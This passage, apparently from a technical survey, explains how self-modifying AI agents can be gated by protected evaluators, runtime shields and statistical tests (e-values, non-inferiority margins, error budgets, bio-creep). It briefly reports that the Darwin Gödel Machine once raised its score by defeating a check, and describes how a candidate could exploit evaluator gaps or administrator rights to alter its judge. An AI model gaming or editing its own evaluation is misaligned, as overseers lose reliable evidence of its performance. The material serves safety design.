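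Other researchers have changed the logic or the kind of agent. Weaver's system can prove that all its theorems are "assertible", but it does not allow the general inference that whatever is assertible is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties persist in self-modifying agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

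The Löbian obstacle does not stop today's self-modifying agents, because they do not require proofs before changing themselves. It does show how hard it is for a system to justify its own judge. Developers can avoid this problem by justifying the judge themselves and preventing the system from changing it.

### The verification layer

In Wu and colleagues' design, candidates may change anything except the verification layer, and they cannot bypass it. This layer consists of the evaluator, the access to test data, the code that turns results into a decision, and the record of how much of the error budget (the total permitted probability of a false adoption) the system has already used. The statistical guarantee assumes that the layer carries out the declared rule correctly, so it does not cover bugs in the layer.

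Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own tools and working methods. It judges changes by benchmark tests instead of the proofs Schmidhuber required. Each new agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Later rounds start from agents in the archive, including mediocre ones that may lead to better ones. The language models stay fixed, as do the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which agent to modify next. In 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In one run, however, the machine improved its score by defeating a check.

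Some systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems in which the procedure that produces modifications is itself editable. A good gate still works in such systems because its error rate does not depend on who or what proposes the changes, but it would not work if the evaluator were also editable. Wei and colleagues therefore allow candidates to revise the agent's internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment, which includes the scoring and the records that determine the result.

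The fixed layer needs its own accounts and permissions, because an agent with administrator rights on the computer that runs the evaluator can change the evaluator regardless of the written rule. Even a well-protected evaluator can have gaps in its scoring, and a candidate that exploits them will pass without changing a protected file.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change the evaluator, since a benchmark may have become too easy or some of its answers may be wrong. But they cannot send such a change through the ordinary gate. If the old evaluator judges a candidate that comes with a new evaluator, it measures only the candidate's performance and nobody examines the new evaluator, while a new evaluator that makes the decision approves itself.

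A new score also breaks the chain of comparisons between versions. Suppose the true scores of three versions are as follows, and the developers replace the old score with the new one after adopting version 5:

| Version | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 72 | 60 |
| 6 | 68 | 62 |

Suppose version 5 beats version 4 on the old score, and version 6 beats version 5 on a new one. Both approvals were correct by the score in use, but version 6 may still be worse than version 4 on both scores. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the new test is valid, and a consistent tally of how much of the allowed error has already been used. Someone other than the proposer should decide whether to accept that argument. Comparing the current version with a few older ones on the new score would reveal such a decline.

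### The four layers of SEA

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, divides an agent called SEA into four layers, with different rules for how each may change. The first is a language model whose weights never change. The second is a small adapter. In SEA's experiments, the adapter was only a set of probabilities for choosing which short strategy instruction to add to the agent's prompt at each attempt. The third is the harness, whose functions include limiting the number of steps the agent may take. Every structural edit to the harness creates a new version of the agent, so each decision can be traced to the version that made it.

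The fourth layer, the controller, stays outside the working agent. It updates the adapter every round and the harness less often, and it keeps the gates, the error budget and a log. For each round, it records whether it accepted, held or rejected a change, or found no adequate solution. If it finds none, the current version stays in place.

If the base model is frozen, new data cannot poison its weights or erase old skills from them, and developers can restore an earlier agent by restoring its adapter and harness. But changes to the harness can still make a frozen model harmful. For example, a model that could only write text can delete files once the harness gives it a command line.

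The published guarantees for SEA's components mostly assume that the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner. In SEA the agent influences both, and Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees still hold when the components are combined. The experiments also omitted the gate for harness edits because it took too long to run, so they don't show how that gate performs in live use. Edits to the harness can give the agent new powers more easily than edits to other parts.

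### How small steps add up

A rule can also limit how far a candidate may be from the incumbent, as SEA's does for its adapter. The controller first tries a proposed adapter on a small set of past tasks and calculates an upper bound on how much the agent has forgotten. The gap between this bound and the maximum permitted forgetting determines the longest step the adapter may take, so steps must become shorter as the agent approaches the maximum.

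Even if the rules limit the size of each step, many steps can add up to a large change. If each step is at most 0.1 long, 100 steps can move the adapter as far as 10 from its starting point. Steps in random directions would typically move it only about 1 away, because many of them cancel out. But a gate that keeps selecting for the same score is likely to push the system repeatedly in similar directions, so it is safer to plan for a distance of 10.

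Developers often limit behaviour instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe and a risky action. If the old version takes the risky action with probability p and the new one with probability q, the divergence of the new version from the old is

KL = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

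Suppose also that the rule permits a divergence of 0.01 per update, and that the original version takes the risky action 1% of the time. The first update can raise this to 2.7%, the second to 5.3% and the third to 8.7%. After ten updates, the agent can be taking the risky action half the time. Its divergence from the original is then about 1.6, although the ten permitted amounts add up to only 0.1. This is because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so ten steps in the same direction can produce about a hundred times the divergence of one.

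Also limiting the distance from the original version solves this. If the divergence from the original may never exceed 0.01, the probability of the risky action stays at or below 2.7% however many updates follow. SEA's limit on forgetting includes such a term, which grows as the adapter moves away from a fixed starting point. However, this kind of limit may prevent a system from ever learning a very different way of working, even if it would be better.

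Permitted losses on old tasks accumulate too. Wei and colleagues show that the total loss on an old group of tasks can reach the sum of the losses the rule allows at each later update. If the rule allows a loss of half a percentage point per update, the total loss after 20 updates can be ten points.

The effect of a step limit also depends on whether it measures changes in parameters or in behaviour. Small changes in parameters can cause large changes in behaviour. Suppose one input to a model's final calculation has the value 500, and training changes its weight by 0.01. The score of the corresponding answer changes by 5, and if the model uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, the odds of that answer change by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Conversely, swapping two internal units of a neural network along with all their connections may change many weights by large amounts without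 changing the function the network computes.

SEA's adapter is an exception because it is so simple. If none of the scores behind its probabilities changes by more than 0.1, the probability of each instruction rises by at most 22%. If the model, harness and task also stay the same, the probability of any outcome rises by at most 22% too, because it is an average over the instructions, weighted by their probabilities. An error that occurred 1% of the time would then occur at most 1.22% of the time.

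No such calculation is available for the harness. Replacing "less than" with "greater than" in a permission check changes one character but can reverse the agent's access rights. Sengupta counts any change to the harness as one unit of distance and estimates its effect from the agent's results. Even a direct measurement of behaviour can miss a dangerous change if it averages over typical inputs. If a candidate does something disastrous on one request in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average behaviour barely changes.

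### Shields and fallback controllers

A runtime shield limits what a learned system can do without changing it. The shield checks each action before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that breaks a fixed rule. Often a fallback controller, a simple program that engineers understand well, then takes over. In Fallenstein and Soares' agent, which has this structure, an untrusted component suggests an action and must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. If the proof is invalid or missing, the agent takes the default action. As long as the axioms are true, the agent does at least as well as its default, even if the untrusted component is useless.

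A shield on a warehouse robot, for example, can work without such proofs. Suppose the robot must not hit a wall, it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and its shield checks it every tenth of a second. At v metres per second, braking takes v²/4 metres, and the robot may travel another 0.1·v metres before the next check. If the wall is one metre away, the shield can permit speeds up to about 1.8 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, braking alone would take the whole metre, so the robot would hit the wall if it waited until the next check to brake.

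The shield permits an action only if the robot will still be able to stop safely afterwards. Otherwise, the robot brakes. If the robot can stop safely at the beginning, it can therefore stop safely after every permitted action. This argument does not depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can replace the controller every night without repeating the argument, as long as the brakes, sensors and shield stay the same. If the brakes wear out or the floor is wet, the calculation no longer holds.

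The fallback must also be safe when it takes over. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a default that is at least unlikely to destroy the world, but doing nothing is dangerous for a car on a motorway or a ventilator. The laboratory in Sichuan has a better fallback. If its model fails, it can return to the usual resistance test, which is slower but does not depend on the model.

Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorisation checks outside the parts that a robot may edit. Restoring old software cannot undo an injury the robot has already caused. For software agents, they suggest spending limits and expiring permissions. They add that creating a new tool should not give an agent the authority to use it.

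A shield needs a definition of "unsafe" that a program can check in time. A program can check "No payment above $500 without approval", but an agent could make twenty payments of $499, so the shield has to keep a running total. "Do not deceive the user" is harder to check because whether a statement deceives somebody depends on what is true and what that person already believes. Developers can train a second model to recognise deception and use it as a shield, but that model will sometimes be wrong. The shield then no longer guarantees the limit, and developers have to test it to measure its error rate, as they would for any other learned component.

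## The test that a single change must pass

A candidate that changes only the permitted parts of a system must still pass the gate. Wu and colleagues took two candidates through a complete test with ResNet-18, a small neural network, which they used to sort photographs into 100 classes. They trained it for 90 passes through the training images and made the result the incumbent. They then trained three copies for 20 more passes at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The best copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the incumbent on a set of development images, so it became the candidate.

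A proposer may use development images any number of times, because they do not count as evidence at the gate. Before the test, the researchers froze the candidate and incumbent versions, the score, and the number of test images, and reserved an error allowance of 2.5%. They drew 25,000 images at random from a separate pool and ran both versions on every one. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 images, and only the incumbent was right on 954.

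The test ignores images on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement favours it with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least 3,941 heads in 4,895 tosses of a fair coin, which is practically zero. The candidate passed, and the researchers installed it. They also used its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, to check that the next round started from this version, because the test result applies only to the version tested.

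In the next round, the best of three new copies led the new incumbent by 0.43 points on the development images. In the real test, this candidate alone was right on 401 images and the incumbent alone on 405. If a coin toss had decided which was right on each of those 806 images, the candidate would have done at least that well about 57% of the time. The allowance for this test was 0.83%, so the incumbent stayed. On a further 12,804 images, the candidate was only 0.04 points more accurate than the incumbent. Its lead on the development images was probably mostly luck, since picking the best of three copies on the same images favours the luckiest.

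Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. In the second test, each version was right about 77% of the time. If each had run on a separate set of 25,000 images, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.38 points. With shared images it was 0.11 points, because the versions disagreed on only 806 of them. Matching that precision with separate sets would take about 11 times as many images per version.

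The result applies only to the frozen version. It doesn't show that the same learning rate would help in another training run. To show that, a developer would have to repeat the training many times and treat each run as one observation.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and several measures

This gate uses a superiority test, whose null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent (Δ ≤ 0). A non-inferiority test uses the same data but a lower threshold, −ε. Suppose the estimated gain is 0.5 points and the data rule out a loss of more than 1.2 points at the chosen confidence level. The candidate fails a superiority test because it might be slightly worse, but it passes a non-inferiority test with a margin ε of 2 points.

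The right test depends on the purpose of the change. If the developer wants a more accurate model, a superiority test on accuracy is appropriate. If the new version costs half as much to run or closes a security hole, it only needs to be about as accurate as the old one.

Most systems have more than one measure that matters. The acceptability rule of Feng and colleagues, described earlier, requires a candidate to be better than the incumbent on at least one measure and worse by no more than the margin on any other.

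The margins exist because many measures trade off against each other. Lowering a diagnostic model's cut-off can catch more cases, but it also causes more false alarms. A better model offers better combinations of sensitivity and specificity, yet at its chosen cut-off one of the two may be slightly lower than before. With margins of zero, such a model would fail the test.

The rule can also accept bad trade-offs. With margins of five points, a successor to the brain-scan software ContaCT could pass after losing four points of sensitivity and gaining only a tenth of a point of specificity. A missed blockage is usually worse than a false alarm, so sensitivity should have the narrower margin. Feng and colleagues use one margin per measure for simplicity, but they note that each margin could also depend on how good the incumbent is.

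The gate has only estimates of how well the two versions perform, so it needs a statistical test for each part of the rule. The candidate must pass a non-inferiority test on every measure. Each of these tests can use the full alpha of, say, 2.5%, because a candidate that is too poor on sensitivity, for example, can pass only if it passes the sensitivity test by chance. The candidate must also pass a superiority test on at least one measure. These tests need a stricter alpha, because a candidate that is better on no measure could pass any one of them by chance. With two measures, a simple correction is to test each for superiority at 1.25%.

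Suppose ContaCT's manufacturer tests a candidate on 1,000 scans with a blockage and 1,000 without, and the two versions disagree on 10% of each. The standard error of each difference is then about one point. If sensitivity falls by 2 points in the test, the lower confidence limit is about −4, which is within the margin of 5. If specificity rises by 3 points, its stricter lower limit is about +0.8, which shows superiority, so the candidate passes. With 250 scans of each kind, the standard errors double and the lower limit for sensitivity falls to −5.9, so the candidate would fail with the same observed results.

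Each additional measure makes a good candidate less likely to pass. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent measures has a 59% chance of passing all five.

### A test with a fixed number of tasks

The coin-toss test works when every task ends in success or failure. For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a test based on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one task, so that X lies between −1 and 1. For n independent tasks, the probability that the average of X exceeds its true mean by t or more is at most e^(−nt²/2). Setting this equal to alpha and solving for t gives the allowance for luck. The candidate passes if

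average of X > √(2·ln(1/α)/n)

The average for a candidate with a true gain of Δ may fall below Δ by chance, but with probability at least 1 − β it is no lower than Δ − √(2·ln(1/β)/n). The candidate therefore passes with at least that probability if Δ is larger than the sum of this square root and the one in the allowance. Solving for n gives the sample-size formula quoted earlier.

To detect a gain of 0.02 with 90% power at an alpha of 0.025, the gate needs about 59,000 paired tasks, or 118,000 runs. At ten cents a run, testing one candidate costs about $12,000. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks.

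For a non-inferiority test, Δ + ε replaces Δ in the formula because the margin increases the candidate's distance from the threshold. With a margin of 0.02, an equally good candidate still needs 59,000 tasks, while one that is better by 0.02 needs about 15,000.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which X is always −1 or 1, but two versions of the same system usually agree on most tasks. If they disagree on 10% of them and the true gain is again 0.02, the coin-toss test needs only about 2,700 tasks for the same power. A developer whose scores are pass or fail should therefore use the coin-toss test.

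Both tests require the developer to fix the number of tasks, n, beforehand. If the candidate narrowly fails, the developer can't add another thousand tasks and test again at the same threshold, because repeated testing inflates false positives, as it does in clinical trials.

### A betting game that allows any number of looks

A test based on an e-value removes this restriction. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, on every task, bets a quarter of her money that the candidate will do better than the incumbent. Her money grows by 25% if only the candidate succeeds, shrinks by 25% if only the incumbent succeeds, and stays the same if they tie. In general, each task multiplies her money by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction she stakes.

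If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the average of X is zero or less, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the gambler's expected money never exceeds her original dollar. Her money after any number of tasks is therefore an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better. A large e-value is evidence that the candidate is better, because she would rarely win that much if it were not.

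Suppose the candidate wins on 30 tasks and loses on 10. The gambler then has

1.25³⁰ · 0.75¹⁰ ≈ $45

The gate adopts the candidate if her money reaches 1/α, or $20 when α is 5%, so this candidate passes. If the wins and losses had been evenly spread, it would have passed after about 30 of the 40 disagreements.

The gate may check her money after every task because no rule for when to stop playing can make an unfavourable game profitable. Suppose a worthless candidate gave her more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If she planned to stop there, her expected money would be more than a dollar (5% of $20). But her expected money in this game can never exceed a dollar, so the probability of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 5%. Jean Ville proved this result in 1939, and statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid.

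With an e-value, a committee can schedule an extra look because the last result was nearly significant, which a group sequential trial doesn't allow. A developer can stop early when a candidate is clearly better, or add more test tasks when the gambler has $15. But the developer may not restart the game at $1 after a bad run and ignore the first attempt.

This freedom weakens the evidence from any given set of results. If the developer had committed to exactly 40 disagreements, the coin-toss test would give 30 wins a p-value of 0.0011. The e-value of 45 gives a weaker p-value of 1/45, or 0.022.

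The developer must also choose the stake before seeing the results. A stake of one half would have turned the same results into $187, but too large a stake can stop a good candidate from ever passing. At λ = 0.25, the gambler's money tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 56% of the disagreements, so a candidate that wins 55% has only about an even chance of reaching $20, however many tasks it runs.

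Wu and colleagues saw this problem in a simulation with a stake of 0.2 and a candidate that won 55% of the time. The candidate passed within 512 observations in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 73.3% for the best possible test of the same size. One remedy is to divide the dollar among several gamblers with different stakes and use their total. The total is still a valid e-value, and one of the stakes may suit the candidate. In this simulation, though, the candidate passed slightly less often with six stakes (25.6%) than with one.

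For a non-inferiority test, the gambler receives a small bonus on each task, so the multiplier becomes 1 + λ(X + ε). With a margin ε of 0.05 and a stake λ of 0.25, every tie increases her money by 1.25%. A candidate that behaves exactly like the incumbent passes after 242 tasks, although it would never pass a superiority test.

All these thresholds apply to a single candidate. If a series of changes shares one error budget, each test has a smaller alpha, and the gambler must reach a higher sum.

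### The Two-Gate rule

Agents that rewrite their own harness usually start from tasks they have failed, so their changes tend to help there and may do damage elsewhere. Cai and colleagues built a rule that measures the two effects separately. Let Z be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails. L is the average gain on those tasks multiplied by Z, which makes it their contribution to the overall average. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks where the incumbent succeeded. In the worst case, every change there is a loss, so the overall gain satisfies

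Δ ≥ L − (1 − Z)·D

The Two-Gate rule requires an estimated L of at least τ and an estimated D of at most δ. The developer must set τ high enough to cover the whole permitted loss, (1 − Z)·δ, plus possible measurement errors. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks (Z = 0.30) and a candidate repairs a third of them, so that L is 0.10. If δ is 0.05, the permitted loss on the other 70% is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Apart from measurement error, the candidate improves the average by at least 0.10 − 0.035 = 0.065.

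The procedure keeps the failures that prompt a change separate from those that test it. The agent proposes a candidate from one batch of failures. The developer freezes the candidate, collects a new batch of the incumbent's failures and a sample of ordinary tasks, and runs both versions several times on the new failures and on the sampled tasks where the incumbent succeeded. The incumbent has to repeat the tasks it just failed because otherwise a task it fails one time in ten would count as a complete failure, and almost any candidate would seem to have fixed it. After adopting a candidate, the developer needs new records because the new incumbent fails different tasks.

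A rule that measures the absolute size of changes can reject a candidate for *improving* too much on tasks that already worked. It also counts random variation as change. If two identical agents each succeed 90% of the time on every task and run once per task, they will differ on 18% of tasks on average, far above a δ of 0.05. Running each task several times reduces this error but takes several times as much compute.

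D is also only an average. With δ at 0.05, a candidate could fail every task in a group that makes up 5% of the tasks that used to work. If that group consists of all requests in one language, people who write in that language lose the service. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size, but it needs more data.

The rule also has a ceiling. An agent with an average score of J, on a scale from 0 to 1, can gain at most 1 − J. If the permitted loss and the measurement errors add up to at least that much, no candidate can pass. Improvement under the Two-Gate rule is therefore possible only while

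J < 1 − (1 − Z)·δ − measurement error

If every task is either a success or a failure, Z equals 1 − J. With δ at 0.05 and perfect measurement, an agent that succeeds on more than about 95% of its tasks can make no further changes. If the measurement errors add up to another 0.05, this limit falls to about 90%.

This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent, because the rule counts the maximum permitted loss against every candidate, even one that does no damage. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, Measured-margin validation, which subtracts the candidate's own estimated losses and an allowance for error. When calculating those losses, it ignores improvements on tasks that already worked. A harmless candidate can pass this rule above the Two-Gate ceiling.

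Testing still takes more runs as the agent's score, J, approaches 100%, because the remaining gains become too small to detect with few runs. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable test needs a number of candidate runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − J). This lower bound is ten times as high at 99% as at 90%, if the share of tasks marked as failures stays the same.

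Long before that point, a strict gate with few test tasks refuses most good candidates. Cai and colleagues generated 288 outputs meant to improve an agent that solves data-science problems, and tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. Only two passed. In a separate evaluation with fresh runs, between 26% and 39% of the outputs, depending on how the agent produced them, appeared to meet the 5-point target. Those percentages are imprecise, with 90% intervals that together run from 3% to 65%. But further runs of one refused candidate confirmed a gain of at least 5.6 points on the evaluation tasks. The gate had refused it because 48 tasks were enough to establish with confidence only a 3.8-point contribution from repaired failures.

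### Deciding a batch of candidates at once

Developers can also save test runs by comparing several candidates with the same incumbent. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes BranchCert, a method for testing a batch of candidates on a fixed list of tasks. The scores form a table with one row for each version and one column for each task. Filling the whole table would determine which candidates are good enough on those tasks, but each cell requires one run. BranchCert fills only enough cells to establish either that a particular candidate meets the requirements or that none does. If the money runs out first, the verdict is "undecided" and the incumbent stays.

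An exact version of the method allows for every possible value of the missing scores. If a candidate must beat the incumbent by at least 2 successes on 100 tasks and leads by 12 after 50, it could still lose on all the remaining 50, so the exact method has to continue. The method can save some runs by running the incumbent first, because no candidate can gain on a task the incumbent already solves.

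The statistical version runs the tasks in random order. The first 50 are then a random half of the list, and a lead of 12 on them would be unlikely if the candidate fell short overall. BranchCert measures how unlikely with a betting game like the one above, adapted to a list that shrinks as tasks are run. All candidates follow the same order, so each of the incumbent's runs can be reused in every comparison.

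Another form of the test uses earlier versions' scores from previous rounds to predict how each candidate will do relative to the incumbent on each task. It makes these predictions before drawing the random order, then bets only on the difference between prediction and result. Accurate predictions leave less random variation, so the test reaches a verdict sooner. Poor predictions make the test longer but do not raise its error rate.

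Wang and colleagues tested BranchCert on six series of eight rounds in which a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrote its own system prompt. Each round had eight candidates and 3,000 tasks, and a full table took 27,000 runs. A candidate had to gain at least two points on mathematics problems and lose no more than two on general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Average share of the table it needed |
|---|---|
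| Exact | 39.9% |
| Random order | 23.2% |
| Random order with predictions from earlier rounds | 19.4% |

In 384 replays with different random orders, neither statistical version gave a wrong verdict. No candidate was good enough in 41 of the 48 rounds, so it matters that this verdict can be reached with little testing. A common shortcut accepts the first candidate that beats the incumbent on three random tasks and does no worse on a small control set. It accepted an inadequate candidate in 57.8% of the replays.

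The savings vary. On public results for closely matched models, BranchCert needed 37.8% of the table, while the exact method needed 44.7%. Computing savings are also smaller than the savings in scores, because graphics processors run tasks in batches and some of those runs turn out to be unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues reran one round from scratch, the statistical versions generated 48% to 62% of the text a full table would have required.

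The error guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The scores must be 0 or 1.
- The developer must fix the predictions before drawing the random order. With a fixed order instead of a random one, 20.8% of the verdicts on the public results were wrong.
- A task's score must not depend on when it runs or on which other tasks are in its batch.
- The incumbent's stored scores must be the ones the comparison uses.
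- The error levels of all rounds must add up to no more than the total alpha.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the scores in that table. When Wang and colleagues repeated the runs of one round, about 6% of the scores changed, although they had set the model to choose its most likely words every time. A candidate that narrowly qualifies in one table might therefore fail in another. The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks outside the list. On 500 new mathematics problems, the final prompts were on average 4.9 points better than the original ones, with a standard error of 1.9, but almost half of the total improvement came from one of the six series, which gained 13.8 points.

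## Limiting errors over a long series of changes

A system can deteriorate over the years even if every candidate is tested carefully at a gate. If a developer tests enough candidates, some bad ones will pass by luck. And if the rule tolerates small losses, they can add up to a large one even when every test gives the right answer.

Suppose a developer tests one candidate a month at a significance level of 5%, each on fresh data, and every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. After five years, or 60 tests, the probability of at least one false adoption is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the expected number is three. A stricter level only delays this. At 1% per test, the probability reaches 95% after 299 tests instead of 59. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, conclude that a level chosen without regard to the number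 of tests does not control errors over a long series.

### Bio-creep

Permitted losses can add up even without any bad luck. In the earlier example with five-point margins, the brain-scan software ContaCT could go from 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity to 83% and 91%, and then to 85% and 87%. Each change loses four points on one measure and gains two on the other, but together they leave the software two points worse than the original on both. After ten changes alternating in this way, it would be at 77% and 79%.

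Larger tests do not help, because the rule permits a loss within the margin, and more data make it easier to show that the loss is that small. A candidate that loses four points of sensitivity passes the non-inferiority test about 17% of the time with 1,000 blocked-vessel scans, as in the earlier test, and about 89% of the time with 10,000.

Medical statisticians know this problem from drug trials. When an effective drug exists, it is often unethical to give seriously ill patients a placebo, so the sponsor compares the new drug with the existing one and tries to show that it is worse by no more than a set margin. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, warns that with generous margins, two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs onto the market. In Fleming's example, the existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the margin is 15 points.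 In a trial of 300 patients, a new drug that is truly 10 points worse has an 18% chance of passing. If 60% of patients would recover without treatment, then after two such declines the latest drug would be no better than no treatment. A 10-point margin would make this much less likely, but the trial would need 672 patients for the same power.

Fleming's real example is a series of antifungal drugs for feverish patients with weakened immune systems. The first was approved in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show a benefit. The second did about as well as the first. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 points. Voriconazole would have passed a test that only ruled out its being more than 15 points worse, even though the interval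 shows that it was worse. The FDA's advisers found the evidence inadequate in 2001. If the FDA had approved voriconazole under such a margin, a fourth drug would have needed only to come close to voriconazole.

Fleming treats "bio-creep" as an existing name for this, and Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, also cite a 2003 paper by Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues. To find out how often bio-creep would happen, Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated 1,000 chains of 11 trials for each set of conditions. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and each later one compared a new drug with the current standard. Bio-creep was rare if the standard drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In that case, an ineffective drug was approved at some point in 0% to 6% of the chains, depending on the conditions.

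That result is less reassuring for software than it looks. In these simulations, a new drug had to retain half of the standard's estimated advantage over a placebo, and it became the new standard only if its own estimated effect was larger. Most of the simulations also drew new drugs from a fixed population, so a weak drug did not make the next one weaker. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tested new drugs that were on average slightly weaker variants of the current standard, in a setting where fewer patients responded to the drugs in each successive trial. In that test, 23% of the chains approved an ineffective drug, compared with none when the new drugs' average strength stayed fixed. Software candidates usually derive from the incumbent, so they most resemble the drugs that were variants of the current standard.

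Careless testing speeds up bio-creep. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of the participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. A software test has the same weakness if it contains many tasks that any version can do. If half of the tasks are trivial, a loss of eight points on the others lowers the overall score by only four, which is within a five-point margin.

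### Comparing a candidate with every earlier version

One remedy is to keep using the starting point as a reference. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of trials in migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that originally compared the older drug with a placebo. The equivalent for software is to keep the first release and test every candidate against it. In the ContaCT example, this would stop the third version, which is no better than the original on either measure.

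Feng and colleagues, who published their study as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal *Biometrics* in 2021, found that this protects only the starting level. They compared six policies:

- Blind adopts every candidate.
- Fixed adopts none.
- Reset tests each candidate at 5% against the latest version.
- Baseline tests each candidate at 5% against the original version.
- BAC requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with *every* version adopted so far. It limits the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a recent period. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any of its predecessors.
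- BABR makes the same comparisons but limits ratios of bad approvals to proven improvements.

If the tests made no errors, BAC's rule would keep the system within the margin of the best level it had ever reached on each measure, however many changes followed. To enforce the rule, the gate compares a candidate with the earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the candidate's full alpha, because a bad candidate can be adopted only if it passes the comparison with the first version to which it is unacceptable, and the probability of that is at most alpha. Testing a candidate may take several time points while data accumulate, with interim looks as in a group sequential trial. If the gate adopts another version in the meantime, it adds that version to the comparisons.

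Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with margins of five points for sensitivity and specificity. For BAC they allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time points. They designed one simulation, which lasted 200 time points, to cause bio-creep. Every proposal in it was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next.

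| Policy | Changes adopted, on average | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Reset lost about seven points on both measures in only nine changes. BAC lost about one point of sensitivity, which its margin permits. BAC made no bad approvals in the 50 runs, but 50 runs are too few to rule out an error that occurs in up to 6% of runs.

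Baseline did well here because the original version was also the best. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so almost any proposal could pass a comparison with it. Baseline adopted 42 changes in 100 time points, many of them harmful, and ended at 74.9%. BAC adopted two and ended at 79.9%. Reset did slightly better, at 80.1%, because it tested at a less strict level and the proposals were not designed to exploit it.

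When most proposed changes are good, a more cautious policy delays improvement. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing data set, and its sensitivity rose from 57.4% to about 95% under every policy that allowed changes. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 92.2% for Blind, 84.0% for Reset and 82.5% for BAC, because the stricter gates adopted the improvements later. In a diagnostic device, that delay means missed cases. Comparing a candidate with every predecessor also requires running them all on the new data, so each test takes more computation as the number of adoptions grows.

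### Dividing one error budget among endless tests

Comparing with all earlier versions stops permitted losses from adding up, but the gate still needs a limit on luck. Let δ be the error budget for the system's whole life, and let αₖ be the level of the k-th test, chosen before its data arrive. Let Fₖ be the event that the k-th candidate is unacceptable and the gate adopts it anyway. Then

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ …) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

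This is the union bound. The sum on the right is never too small, and it can be too large because it counts a run with two false adoptions twice. If the levels add up to at most δ, the probability of *ever* making a false adoption is at most δ. The tests need not be independent, but each test's probability of a false adoption must stay within its level whatever happened in earlier rounds, even if those results shaped the candidate.

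A developer who knows that there will be exactly 40 tests can give each of them δ/40. For a series with no planned end, the levels have to shrink. Wu and colleagues suggest

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

The fraction 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the sum is δ times (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) and so on. Everything cancels except the first 1, so the total approaches δ without exceeding it. When δ is 5%, the first two levels are 2.5% and 0.83%. Wu and colleagues used these levels for their two photograph classifiers.

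To pass the kth test, an e-value has to reach 1/αₖ. The first test requires $40, the second $120 and the tenth $2,200, so the gambler's $45 from the earlier example is enough only for the first.

| Test | Level | E-value needed | Disagreements needed if the candidate wins three out of four | Tasks needed to detect a two-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 39 | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 51 | 69,000 |
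| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 81 | 92,000 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 32,800 | 109 | 112,000 |
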